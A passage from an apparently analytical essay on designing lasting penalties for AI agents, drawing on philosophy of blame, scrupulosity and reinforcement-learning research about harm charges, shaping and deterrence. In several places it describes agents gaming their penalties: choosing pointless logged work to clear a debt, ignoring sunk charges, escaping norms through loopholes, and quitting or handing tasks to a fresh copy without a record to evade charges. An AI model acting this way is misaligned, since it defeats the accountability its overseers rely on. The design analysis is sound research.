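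Compensation may be one burden that lasts. Khoury and Matheson accept that Leon may still owe something to the victims of the massacre if he benefited from it, much as people who have benefited from slavery may owe something to its victims' descendants. This kind of duty can also fall on someone who did nothing wrong. If the warehouse company gained from the time the robot saved by ignoring signals, retraining the robot doesn't cancel what the company owes.

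### Suffering enough

Carlsson thinks that a wrongdoer deserves a certain amount of guilt and stops being blameworthy after feeling that much. Fazeli's thesis broadens this from guilt to harm. For Fazeli, people are blameworthy if and only if they deserve "moral harm", a setback to their interests that someone imposes because they deserve it. The amount they deserve depends on the seriousness of the wrong. Each such setback reduces the amount still deserved, and when none is left the person is no longer blameworthy. Someone who steals a friend's fountain pen, for example, may no longer be blameworthy after a public telling-off and a bad afternoon.

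Fazeli explains blameworthiness in terms of harm rather than guilt, partly to account for blaming the dead. Many people think Hitler is still blameworthy, but a dead man can't feel guilt, reform or make amends. Fazeli argues that Hitler's interests can still be harmed.

Fazeli accepts a surprising consequence of the account. An adviser gives bad financial advice and a client loses much of their savings. The adviser feels no guilt, repays nothing and goes on advising people badly. The client then warns others, which damages the adviser's reputation. Fazeli says that the adviser is now less blameworthy, since Fazeli thinks it would be odd if the adviser were equally blameworthy whether or not their reputation suffered.

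The only difference between the two advisers may be that one has been punished less. The client's savings are still missing in both cases. Fazeli's account works better as a theory of when punishment should stop than of when a wrongdoer has nothing left to answer for.

For a robot, a limit on what it deserves would mean a penalty with a fixed total. If the total is 100 units of reward, the designers could deduct 5 a day for 20 days. They could also start at 5 and make each day's deduction 5% smaller than the last, which adds up to 5/0.05, or 100 again, over an unlimited period. A fading penalty can therefore stay within the limit, but only if someone has set the limit first and chosen the rate to match. This again assumes that losing reward harms a robot.

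### Repair and forgiveness

Hannah Tierney argues that wrongdoers remain blameworthy until they have met all their duties of repair. In one of her cases, which Fazeli quotes, Jackie agrees to look after Edie's houseplants, doesn't read the instructions and kills the plants by watering them twice a day. Before Edie gets home, Jackie has felt exactly as guilty as she should and has become a careful person. Tierney argues that Edie can still fittingly blame her, because Jackie hasn't yet apologised or replaced the plants.

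Repair seems the most natural way for a cost to end, because it benefits the victim. It also fits the 40 hours the robot owes. But the wrongdoer can't always make the repair. If the victim has died, Tierney thinks the wrongdoer can meet some duties, such as expressing remorse to others, but will always remain somewhat blameworthy. Suppose the injured worker's team disbands when the robot has done 25 of its hours. Unless the designers have decided who else can receive the remaining 15, the cost becomes permanent by accident.

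Forgiveness might end the burden sooner, but philosophers disagree about how it could. Khoury's *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness* describes a paradox that has troubled many philosophers: only a blameworthy person can appropriately be forgiven, but the appropriate response to a blameworthy person is blame. Clarke uses a related problem to argue against the idea that blameworthiness ends. The best reasons for forgiving someone are that they have apologised, reformed and made amends. If these also remove the person's blameworthiness, there is nothing left to forgive.

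Matheson suggests that forgiving someone could either acknowledge that they are no longer blameworthy or be the final step in making that true. Clarke rejects both suggestions. Someone who stops blaming a person because that person isn't to blame is correcting an error, not forgiving. And if forgiveness were the final step, one victim could make everyone else's blame unfitting. If there were several victims, it would be unclear whether only the last one to forgive had this power. Fazeli accepts that there may be nothing left to forgive, but thinks that saying "I forgive you" can still declare the matter closed.

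Designers don't have to settle this themselves. Clarke allows that a victim who forgives can cancel duties the wrongdoer owes them, and the debt is the part of the robot's burden most clearly owed to somebody. The injured worker's team could waive the remaining hours, but not a speed limit that protects other people, because the team has no right to give up their protection.

### Scrupulosity

A burden can also go on too long because the agent won't give it up. Khoury and Matheson accept that a decent person in the lorry driver's position will look for grounds to reproach himself, but they add that the search is pathological rather than admirable if he has no reason to make it.

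In *Clean hands?*, Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) describe a waitress who checks and rechecks the levels of cleaners and solvents to avoid any risk of poisoning her customers. She has scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder that centres on moral or religious worries. They argue that scrupulosity is a mental illness, not unusual virtue.

*Clean hands?* identifies three main signs:

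- **Perfectionism.** Nothing short of a flawless record is good enough.
- **Chronic doubt and intolerance of uncertainty.** Any remaining chance of having done wrong is unbearable.
- **Moral thought-action fusion.** Having a bad thought seems almost as wrong as acting on it, so a waitress who pictured poisoning someone might feel like a poisoner.

The second sign explains why more checking doesn't help. The waitress wants certainty, but a check can only make a mistake less likely. If each check catches nine mistakes in ten, one check leaves a tenth of the risk and two leave a hundredth, but no number of checks removes it all. Each check also gives her something new to doubt, since she may not have looked properly. If a check brings relief, she has a reason to check again when the worry returns.

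Scrupulosity can make people behave worse as well as feel worse. According to *Clean hands?*, the anxiety distorts moral judgment, and people with the condition act mainly to soothe it rather than to respond to what matters morally. While the waitress inspects a bottle for the tenth time, a customer with a nut allergy may be waiting to ask her about the sauce. If someone apologises to a friend every day for the same unkind remark, the friend soon ends up comforting him. In a review titled *Clean Hands*, Radden describes the problem as too much attention to one's own moral responses, and notes that it interferes with relationships and the ability to function.

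### Telling scrupulosity from conscientiousness

An artificial agent could behave like the waitress without feeling anxious. A badly chosen penalty, for example, might make a robot stop every few metres to rescan an empty aisle. Its designers would need to distinguish this from proper care, and they could draw three tests from the psychiatric description.

The first test is whether the agent responds to evidence. The designers could lock the gates to the aisle, give the robot reliable confirmation that nobody is inside, and see whether it speeds up. When they unlock the gates, it should slow down again. A conscientious robot would adjust its caution to the risk, while a scrupulous one would move slowly either way. A permanent ban fails this test because no evidence can lift it, and it may also keep the robot from collecting that evidence.

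Proportion is harder to judge, because a very careful agent may simply value safety highly. *Clean Hands*, a review of the book in First Things, recalls that Rabbi Moshe Feinstein once ruled that Jewish law allows a person to play ball for a living despite the danger of injury. He cited a Talmudic precedent about fruit pickers who climb trees, reasoning that people needn't avoid risks that are a normal and reasonable part of earning a living. This gives a standard, but not a way to measure how far an agent has departed from it.

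A robot's designers can work out how bad it would have to consider an injury for its behaviour to be justified. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the robot will hit someone round the corner unless it stops, an injury counts as a loss of 200, and each scan takes time worth 0.1. Each scan independently has a 9 in 10 chance of detecting a person who is there, and the robot stops if it detects anyone. The first scan cuts the expected loss from 2 to 0.2 and the second cuts it to 0.02, so both are worth making. A third would save only 0.018, which is less than the value of the time it takes. If an injury counted as ten times as great a loss, the robot should make three scans. A tenth scan would be justified only if an injury counted as a loss of about 11 billion, so a robot that makes ten scans is far stricter than its designers.

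The last test is whether the agent is trying to help the victim or just to clear its own record. The designers could let the robot choose between an unlogged hour of carrying boxes that helps the injured worker's team and a pointless hour of carrying that reduces its recorded debt. They could also let the team ask for something else, such as quiet in the aisle, and see whether the robot stops bringing boxes. A conscientious agent would do what helps the team in both cases. But if the robot's reward depends only on the logged balance, it will choose the pointless hour, and the people who wrote the reward will be at fault.

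## Should the charge follow the harm done or the risk taken?

Before a robot can owe hours of carrying or lose reward every day, its designers have to decide which events count against it. They have at least three options. An outcome charge applies whenever something bad happens around the robot. A causal charge applies only if the robot's action caused the bad outcome. A risk charge applies when the robot does something too dangerous, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

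| What happens | Outcome charge | Causal charge | Risk charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shelf collapses on a worker as the robot passes | Yes | No | No |
| The robot runs a stop signal and breaks a worker's foot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot runs a stop signal and nobody is there | No | No | Yes |
| The robot takes a risk worth taking and breaks a worker's foot | Yes | Yes | No |

The faultless lorry driver belongs in the last row. Anyone who thinks he deserves no penalty should therefore prefer the risk charge when a penalty is meant to reflect what an agent deserves. The causal charge fits a debt to the victim better, because the worker's claim on the robot comes from what the robot did to him.

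### Charging only for what the agent caused

Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, built a causal test of blame into the training of a learning agent, so that the agent is charged only for harm it caused. In the paper's example, Albert is camping in a dry forest and can choose a safe site or an unsafe one that is easier to reach but where his fire will burn the forest down. A pyromaniac will burn the forest whatever Albert does. An agent in Albert's place gets 10 points for the safe site, 20 for the unsafe one and −100 when the forest burns. Since the forest always burns, the safe site comes to −90 and the unsafe one to −80, so an agent charged for the outcome learns to start the fire itself.

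The forest would have burned even if Albert had camped safely, so asking what would have happened otherwise doesn't settle whether his unsafe camp was a cause. Herlau instead uses a definition of actual causation from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, an action caused an outcome if both happened and the outcome would not have happened without the action under some suitable setting of the other facts, which can differ from what actually happened. If the pyromaniac stays at home, the forest burns if Albert camps unsafely and survives if he doesn't, so his unsafe camp counts as a cause.

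The agent also has to learn which causes it controls. For each cause, Herlau's method estimates the time from the agent's action to that cause, divides it by the longest delay the agent could have achieved, and subtracts the result from 1 to get a blame factor. An action that brings a fire forward from step 100 to step 1 has a blame factor of 0.99. The method multiplies the −100 by the highest blame factor. In the experiment, the factor was 0.989 for the agent's own unsafe fire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's. That makes the unsafe site worth about −79 and the safe one about 10, and the trained agents reliably chose the safe one.

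Under Herlau's blame factor, an agent that makes a dangerous mistake is still blamed for the fire, even if it acts perfectly from then until the fire starts. If it gets back to safety first, the blame resets. Herlau argues that a habitually reckless driver who has an accident on a day of careful driving should not be blamed for it. The penalty therefore depends on history, but it isn't a lasting cost, because no blame carries over once the danger has passed.

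An agent that is charged only for what it causes may also look for loopholes. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) discusses a related problem, where a learning agent escapes a norm by making it stop applying. One remedy in the paper is to charge the agent for not complying only if it was responsible for the norm no longer applying. A robot would be charged for crossing if it had switched off the stop signal itself, but not if a power cut had.

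All of this requires a person to supply a causal diagram, which is easy for a forest with two suspects and much harder for a busy warehouse.

### Harm compared with a default

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, given what actually happened, with cases where they would have been worse off counted as zero.

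The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Since the survival rate is the same, a charge based on outcomes would be the same for both treatments. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient, while the first treatment's is zero.

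An agent can then maximise U minus λ times the harm, where λ sets how much extra weight a loss gets because the agent caused it. Using trial data on the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. They also proved that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, though the proof doesn't show that such changes are common.

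Whether an act counts as harmful can depend on the default it is compared with. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If prescribing the drug is the default, the comparison shows no harm, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Beckers and colleagues instead set a default level of well-being and count an event as harmful if it is an actual cause of the person falling below that level.

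They seem right about the word "harm". But few people would want to penalise this doctor, so a comparison with standard practice could still be the better trigger for a penalty. That comparison tests conduct more than it measures injury.

Whether an agent caused harm can also depend on which alternatives its action is compared with. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but the rules allow its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have been worse for him, but Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved and escaped unhurt. To base a charge on the harm the car caused, someone has to decide whether alerting Bob was one of its options.

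Charging for unavoidable harm can also disrupt training. A common method raises the penalty until the agent stops breaking a safety rule. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, note that if some violations are unavoidable, the penalty keeps rising and destabilises learning. They charged agents only for violations that a default policy of hard braking would have avoided or made less severe. For a simulated rover on a track with uncertain grip, one version of this charge reduced the chance of harm to 2%, compared with 3% to 10% for the other methods. In a truck-parking task, another version reduced it to 11%, compared with 14% to 23%. Neither version did best in both tasks, so the experiments support the general idea of charging only for avoidable harm better than they support any one formula.

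### Harm rate and harm value

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same kind of comparison to agents that make a series of decisions. Their harm rate is the share of people in a given state who do worse under the chosen action than they would have under a reference action. Their harm value is the average loss, counting zero for everyone who wasn't harmed. If surgery leaves 10 patients in 100 worse off by 5 points each, its harm rate is 0.1 and its harm value is 0.5. A charge based only on the harm rate would ignore severity, so it would be the same for a bruise as for a death.

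The method subtracts a multiple of the estimated harm rate from each outcome and trains the agent on the result. Li and colleagues tested it on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 months of records each. A policy that ignored harm scored 6.06 for outcomes and had a harm rate of 27%. The harm-aware policies had harm rates between 6.5% and 13%, and their outcome scores were 6% to 19% lower. In separate simulations, the researchers knew what each treatment would have done, so they measured the average size of the harm directly. It was lowest under the harm-aware policy.

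The HIV figures are less certain, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on two treatments at once. Suppose surgery works for 60% of patients and medication for 50%. If surgery works for everyone medication would have helped, it harms nobody. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, surgery harms 40%. Nobody can tell from the data which is true, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with three assumed correlations between a patient's outcomes on the two treatments. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, are more cautious and keep the worst-case harm below a limit.

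Li and colleagues start from counterfactual harm, but their penalty charges the agent for risk. It depends on the patient's state and the treatment, so an agent that gives two patients in the same state the same treatment receives the same penalty for each, even if one recovers and the other gets worse.

### Two robots and one injury

Suppose two identical robots each drive once through the narrow aisle, and each trip has a 1% chance of injuring someone. One gets through safely and the other breaks a worker's foot. Besides the penalty of 200 that trains them, the designers could add a charge of either 100 for each injury or 1 for every trip at this level of risk.

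Both charges have an expected value of 1 per trip, so a robot that had an accurate estimate of the risk and maximized expected return would choose the same route under either. But for identical conduct, the risk charge takes 1 from each robot, while the outcome charge takes 100 from one and nothing from the other, which is another case of moral luck. If the designers spread the 100 over 100 days, the unlucky robot will still be charged for that one trip three months later.

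The outcome charge is also harder to learn from. After 100 trips each, about 37% of robots would have owed nothing under it, another 37% would have owed 100, and the remaining 26% would have owed 200 or more. Under the risk charge, every robot would have owed exactly 100.

If a harm has probability p per trip, the variance of the average outcome charge over N trips, divided by the square of its expected value, is (1 − p)/(pN). For rare harms this is roughly 1/(pN). Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the same scaling for yes-or-no safety signals in reinforcement learning. At a risk of 1%, a robot needs about 9,900 trips before the typical error falls to a tenth of the true average. If better brakes cut the risk to 0.1%, it needs about 99,900, because for the same number of trips, the error is larger relative to the true average when the robot is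 safer.

The risk charge avoids this noise but requires more knowledge. An outcome charge requires the designers to know only that an injury happened and which robot was there. A causal charge also requires a model of what would have happened otherwise. A risk charge requires them to know how likely an injury was before the trip began, and they can't simply use the robot's own estimate, because training would then reward it for underestimating the danger.

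Charging 1 for every trip is also stricter than charging only for risks that weren't worth taking. The shortcut gains 3 and has an expected loss of 2, so it is worth taking, and under the narrower rule neither robot should be charged anything extra. If 200 is the right figure for an injury, a further charge on every trip counts the same risk twice.

### When nobody can estimate the risk

Tangri and Calliess also give a good reason to keep counting injuries. They compared how often trained agents exceeded a safety limit with the rate predicted by a bell curve with the same average and spread. They did this in two simulated tasks, one with an ant-like robot on a limited battery and one with a robot that had to steer around hazards. The predicted rate was about 2 million times too low for the ant and about 30,000 times too low for the other robot, so a risk charge based on that curve would have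 been almost zero. The ant exceeded its limit about twice in every 1,000 runs, so a count over 10,000 runs would have found about 20 violations.

Designers can use the number of injuries to set the charge without singling out the robots that happened to cause them. If 100 robots each make 100 trips through the aisle, they should cause 100 injuries, give or take 10. That is enough to estimate the risk of a trip and charge every trip equally.

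This is mainly an argument about learning, though. Once the designers have revised their estimate, continuing to charge the robot adds no information.

An outcome charge is also useful when the robot has information its designers lack. Suppose it can detect one wheel slipping, but nobody monitors the wheels. A flat charge of 1 per trip gives it no reason to slow down, but a charge of 100 for an injury does. Charging the 100 at once or over 100 days gives the same incentive, as long as the total has the same value to the robot when it decides whether to slow down.

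### How people blame lucky and unlucky robots

Designers could avoid some of these calculations by letting people decide how much to blame the robot. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested how such blame depends on luck. They analysed answers from 513 of the 614 people they recruited online in the United States. Each person read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions a dry season left many people ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Participants rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7.

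What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect. But participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain prevented the illness. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, because people usually blame humans more when the outcome is worse. They suspect that once someone has been hurt, people look for a human to hold responsible.

The drop in blame when a robot caused harm was barely significant if the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant if it didn't (p = 0.078). The evidence that outcomes affected blame differently for robots, companies and humans was stronger (p < 0.001). The study used only one story, with about 43 people per version.

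If the effect is real, human blame would be a dangerous training signal. Stuart and Kneer warn that a robot trained on it might come to prefer situations where it knowingly runs a higher risk of harming people. An ordinary charge based on outcomes is unfair to a robot that causes harm through bad luck, but it at least penalizes injuries.

### Charging the wrong agent

People's judgments about causes also depend on whether the actor is a human or an AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings in a follow-up study were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. When the researchers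 swapped the human's and the AI's roles, participants rated the human as more of a cause even where the human and the AI had done the same thing.

Automated investigators also make mistakes. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to read transcripts of several agents working together and find the step that made the task fail. On the longer transcripts, which averaged 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36%. These were failed tasks rather than injuries, and judging by the percentages, the test set probably had only 28 transcripts. Still, an investigator with this record would often charge the right robot for the wrong action. The right action is even harder to identify when the harm occurs long afterward, as in some of Hiremath's experiments.

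Further safe trips by the fleet can correct a mistaken lesson about the aisle. They don't change a lasting charge, so any mistake about the cause remains in the charge until someone reopens the case.

Mistakes also accumulate when charges are permanent. Suppose a warehouse has 10 injuries a year, investigators blame the wrong robot for 18% of them, and each injury leads to a permanent charge of 1 a day. After five years, nine wrongful charges would be running at once. If each charge ended after 100 days, an average of about half a wrongful charge would be running at any time.

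If investigators charge the wrong robot, the one that caused the injury goes uncharged and may keep driving with the same fault. If they also treat an earlier charge as a reason for suspicion, they may blame the innocent robot for the next injury too, and a penalty that rises with each offence will then be twice as large. The designers should therefore keep the sensor logs at least as long as the charge lasts, and let investigators who haven't seen the robot's record reopen the case.

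## What does a lasting penalty do to an agent that plans ahead?

Suppose the investigators penalize the right robot, and the penalty then applies at every later step. If the robot plans ahead, its driving will depend on how much another harm would increase the penalty. Often, the penalty's current size won't affect its driving at all.

This is easy to check in a simpler version of the warehouse. The robot earns 1 for every step it works, and its discount factor is 0.9, so working forever with a clean record is worth 10. It has one more chance to take a shortcut, and the shortcut has a 10% chance of hurting someone. N is the number of harms on its record. A new harm changes the charge from the next step onwards, and for now the robot can't stop working. This version leaves out the one-off penalty that trains the robot, because the question is what the lasting charge adds.

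### Putting the past into the state

Suppose the penalty is 0.5 per step for each past harm. Two identical robots stand at the same spot with the same load, and both turn left. The one with a clean record receives a reward of 1, while the one with two past harms receives 0. This violates the Markov assumption, which standard learning methods rely on, that the present state and action determine the reward.

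The designers can restore the assumption by adding N to the state. N rises by one whenever the robot harms someone, and the reward is 1 − 0.5N. Ordinary algorithms then work as before if the robot can observe N.

Rewards can depend on the past for reasons other than punishment. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.00 in total and playing every day is worth 1.00, but playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.20. So the agent plays today. It faces the same choice tomorrow and plays again, and by repeating this every day it gets only 1.00. To stop after one day of play, it needs a reward that depends on whether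 it has already played. Pitis shows that adding one number to the state for each objective is enough.

The drawback of an exact count is that it can grow for as long as the robot works. Kumar and Yeoh (2025) analyse this problem in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, for agents that share out resources and remember how much each person has received. Their proof carries over to harm. Suppose the robot keeps a separate count for each of five workers and can harm each of them at most once per step. After 1,000 steps, each count has about 1,000 possible values, so the robot has about 10¹⁵ combinations to learn about. If it instead keeps a harm trace for each worker that loses a tenth of its value per step, no trace can exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If each trace is sorted into ten bins, there are 100,000 combinations, however long the robot works.

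The trace also loses information. A value of about 1 could come from one harm just now or two harms seven steps ago. The trace restores the Markov assumption only if the penalty depends on the trace itself and not on the exact count of harms.

### The price of one more harm

Under the penalty of 0.5N, one more harm reduces the reward at every later step by 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total of these reductions is 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 4.5. The shortcut has a 10% chance of causing a harm, so the penalty lowers its expected return by 0.45. The robot takes the shortcut if doing so saves more than 0.45 and goes the long way if it saves less.

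N doesn't appear in this sum. A robot with ten past harms loses 5 per step whichever way it goes, so those losses can't affect its choice. Economists call these sunk costs. The penalty deters harm, but a robot that has hurt somebody drives exactly as it did before.

A flat charge takes 0.5 per step after the first harm and never increases, so it deters only the first harm. An accelerating charge of 0.5N² takes 0.5 per step after one harm, 2 after two and 4.5 after three. Each harm adds more to the charge than the one before, so the deterrent against taking the shortcut again keeps growing.

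| Harms on record | Cost of the shortcut, charge of 0.5N | Cost of the shortcut, flat charge of 0.5 | Cost of the shortcut, charge of 0.5N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 2.25 |

Only the 0.5N² charge makes the robot more careful after it has hurt someone, and that extra caution may not be useful. If the shortcut saves 1, the robot takes it with a clean record but refuses it after one harm, although the danger is the same both times. If 4.5 was the right charge for an injury, the robot now gives up a saving of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.45.

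The flat charge does even worse when shortcuts keep coming. Suppose a shortcut worth 0.3 comes up on every step. A robot that always refuses earns 1 per step, worth 10 in total. After one harm, further harms don't raise the charge, so the robot takes every shortcut and earns 1 − 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.8 per step, worth 8. The first harm therefore lowers its total by only 2. After discounting and allowing for the 10% risk, the expected loss from taking a shortcut is 0.18, less than the 0.3 it saves, so the robot takes shortcuts from the start.

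### A fine paid in instalments

A one-off penalty of 4.5 for each harm would affect the robot's choices in the same way as the charge of 0.5N. Each harm adds 0.5 to the charge at every step from then on. Because the robot discounts future charges, all of those additions together count as much as a single charge of 4.5 at the time of the harm.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a designer can add certain extra rewards without changing the best policy. In this technique, called potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state a number, called its potential, and rewards the agent for the change in potential as it moves from one state to the next. *Inverse RL*, a set of online notes, writes this extra reward as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential, s is the present state and s′ is the next one.

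Give the robot's state a potential of 5N. The shaping reward is then:

- **If nobody gets hurt:** 0.9 × 5N − 5N = −0.5N.
- **If somebody gets hurt:** 0.9 × 5(N + 1) − 5N = 4.5 − 0.5N.

Subtracting a fine of 4.5 from the shaping reward whenever somebody gets hurt leaves −0.5N in both cases, which is the lasting charge. So the charge is a shaping reward plus a one-off fine. The shaping reward doesn't change the best policy, so all the deterrence comes from the fine.

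The same method converts any permanent charge into fines. The accelerating charge is equivalent to fines of 4.5, 13.5 and 22.5, and the flat charge to a single fine of 4.5. If the charge fades over time, only the size of the equivalent fine changes. For example, if the charge is 0.5 times a harm trace that loses a tenth of its value per step, each harm is equivalent to a fine of about 2.4, again regardless of the robot's record. For a planner that can't quit, repair or hide anything, designers gain nothing by making the penalty last.

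The lasting charge may even work less well than the fine, because it has less force for a short-sighted robot than for a patient one, while the fine has the same force for both. With a discount factor of 0.5, a charge of 0.5 per step from the next step onwards has a discounted total of only 0.5, so taking the shortcut leaves the robot 0.05 worse off instead of 0.45.

A robot that is still learning has a further problem. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaping reward has the same effect on several learning algorithms as a different set of starting estimates. In the warehouse, a robot that learns under the lasting charge therefore makes the same updates as one that learns under the fine but starts out overvaluing each state by 5 for every harm on its record. At first, that error cancels the fine, so the robot learns how heavily the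 injury is penalized only after it incurs the later charges. Under the fine alone, it would learn this at once.

### When more harm costs nothing

Criminal law has long had the same problem with penalties that don't increase with the harm. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take 5,000. If the penalty for a minor assault is death, it can't deter the attacker from murder. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the extra discouragement a penalty provides against doing something worse.

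The severity of accidents matters as well as their number. Suppose the robot skids and can steer either into a stack of boxes or into a worker. If any accident triggers the same charge, the charge gives it no reason to choose the boxes. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* shows that steeper penalties for worse acts can lead people who will offend anyway to choose less harmful acts. The result assumes that offenders are equally likely to be caught for every act. If enforcers can choose how hard to pursue each act, the best penalties are equal, because enforcers can deter worse acts by making offenders more likely to be caught for them. A warehouse that investigated every injury but few damaged boxes would therefore give the robot some reason to choose the boxes, even with equal charges.

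Designers can lose marginal deterrence without noticing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines penalties for changing the environment in ways the task doesn't require. One common measure is whether the agent can still get back to some reference state. Any irreversible change then brings the maximum penalty, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. In one of the paper's test environments, an agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it aside and pushing it into a corner, where it stays stuck, are both irreversible by this measure, so the agent takes the quicker route and pushes the box into the corner. Krakovna and colleagues replaced the measure with the average loss in how easily the agent can reach every possible state. Pushing the box into the corner then gets a larger penalty than pushing it aside,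 because it makes more states unreachable.

A safety budget creates the same gap once the agent has exceeded it. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) gives an agent a budget of harm for each run and includes the remainder in its state. While the remainder is zero or more, the agent incurs the ordinary task cost. Once it drops below zero, the agent incurs a fixed penalty *n* on every step instead. In theory *n* is infinite, so the best policy never exceeds the budget if it can avoid doing so, but in practice *n* is a large finite number, such as 200.

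Suppose the warehouse robot is allowed to cause two harms, and a third replaces its reward of 1 per step with a loss of 10. With one shortcut left, taking it loses the robot 9.9 if it has already caused two harms (N = 2) and nothing at any other N. Once the robot has exceeded its allowance, it has no reason to avoid harm or deliver boxes, since it loses 10 per step whatever it does. Before then, if more shortcuts lie ahead, the robot can become sensibly more cautious as each harm reduces its remaining allowance.

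An agent can plan around its remaining budget only if it can see how much is left. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state in a double-pendulum balancing task, the agent left much of its budget unused and performed much worse. In a simpler pendulum task, the removal did little harm because every run started from nearly the same position and used up the budget at a similar rate. An agent can also exceed its budget while it is still learning. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes adjusting the initial budget during training to reduce these violations.

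Some designers keep harm out of the reward altogether. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* separately tracks the rule violations it expects from each action. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it chooses the one with the highest reward. In the thesis's example, a self-driving taxi can illegally stop in the road for a reward of 100, drive to a parking spot at 30 or 50 km/h for a reward of 40 or 60, or speed there at 70 km/h for a reward of 80. It drives at 50 km/h because that has the highest reward of the legal options. If the designers had instead subtracted a penalty of 30 for each violation, stopping in the road would have been worth 70 and the taxi would have stopped. The thesis warns that when reward has no upper limit, some reward will always be large enough to outweigh the penalty for a violation.

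The ledger covers only violations that lie ahead, so a past violation carries no lasting penalty. The ledger can still lose marginal deterrence. One of the thesis's update rules records the worst single upcoming violation of a rule, not the total, so that a longer route isn't rated worse merely because the same signal repeats at every step. As a result, if the taxi can't avoid breaking a rule once, breaking it five times counts as no worse. The thesis also offers an update rule that adds violations up, which suits harms that happen one after another.

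### Reasons to charge more for the next harm

Higher penalties for repeat offenders are common, but *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (Miceli, 2013) notes that economists have struggled to justify them. Part of the difficulty is that the second injury in the table does no more damage than the first, so it isn't clear why its penalty should be three times as large.

*On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that the higher later penalty also deters the first offence, because a first offence creates a record that increases any later penalty. This happens in the warehouse if the robot faces another, unavoidable 10% risk on the next step. Under the charge of 0.5N², a harm now raises the expected penalty from that later risk from 0.45 to 1.35. The expected penalty for taking the shortcut now therefore rises from 0.45 to about 0.53. But designers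 who want an expected penalty of 0.53 could instead raise the penalty for the first harm.

Stigler's argument depends on what the enforcers know. A first offence may be almost an accident, so a heavy penalty would be wasted on it, while a string of offences is evidence about the person's lasting tendency to offend. Miceli's theory also relies on uncertainty, about how much offenders gain. Both arguments give the designers reason to learn from the robot's record. But the designers wrote its reward function and can test its policy in a simulator, so they usually have better ways to find out what it gains and how it drives than waiting for a second injury.

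### If the robot can quit

If the robot can quit at any time, ending both its pay and its charges, its future under the charge of 0.5N is worth 10 with a clean record, 5 after one harm and 0 after two. After a third harm, it would lose 0.5 on every step if it kept working, so it would quit.

This removes the deterrent for a robot that has already hurt two people. At N = 2 it earns 1 and pays 1. A further harm costs it nothing, because it can leave before the higher charge starts, so it will take any shortcut that saves time. The option to quit also weakens the accelerating charge. After a second harm the robot would lose 1 per step and quit, so that harm costs it only the pay it gives up, which is worth 4.5, instead of 13.5. The shortcut therefore costs 0.45 at N = 1, the same as with a clean record.

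A robot might quit in this sense by refusing jobs or staying on its charger, and a software agent might end a task early or pass it to a fresh copy with no record. Designers can remove the added incentive to idle by applying the penalty whether or not the robot works. A penalized robot that stops then gives up a reward of 1 per step, the same as a robot with no penalty. This doesn't remove the incentive to hand work to a fresh copy, unless the copy inherits the record.

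### Contracts that remember

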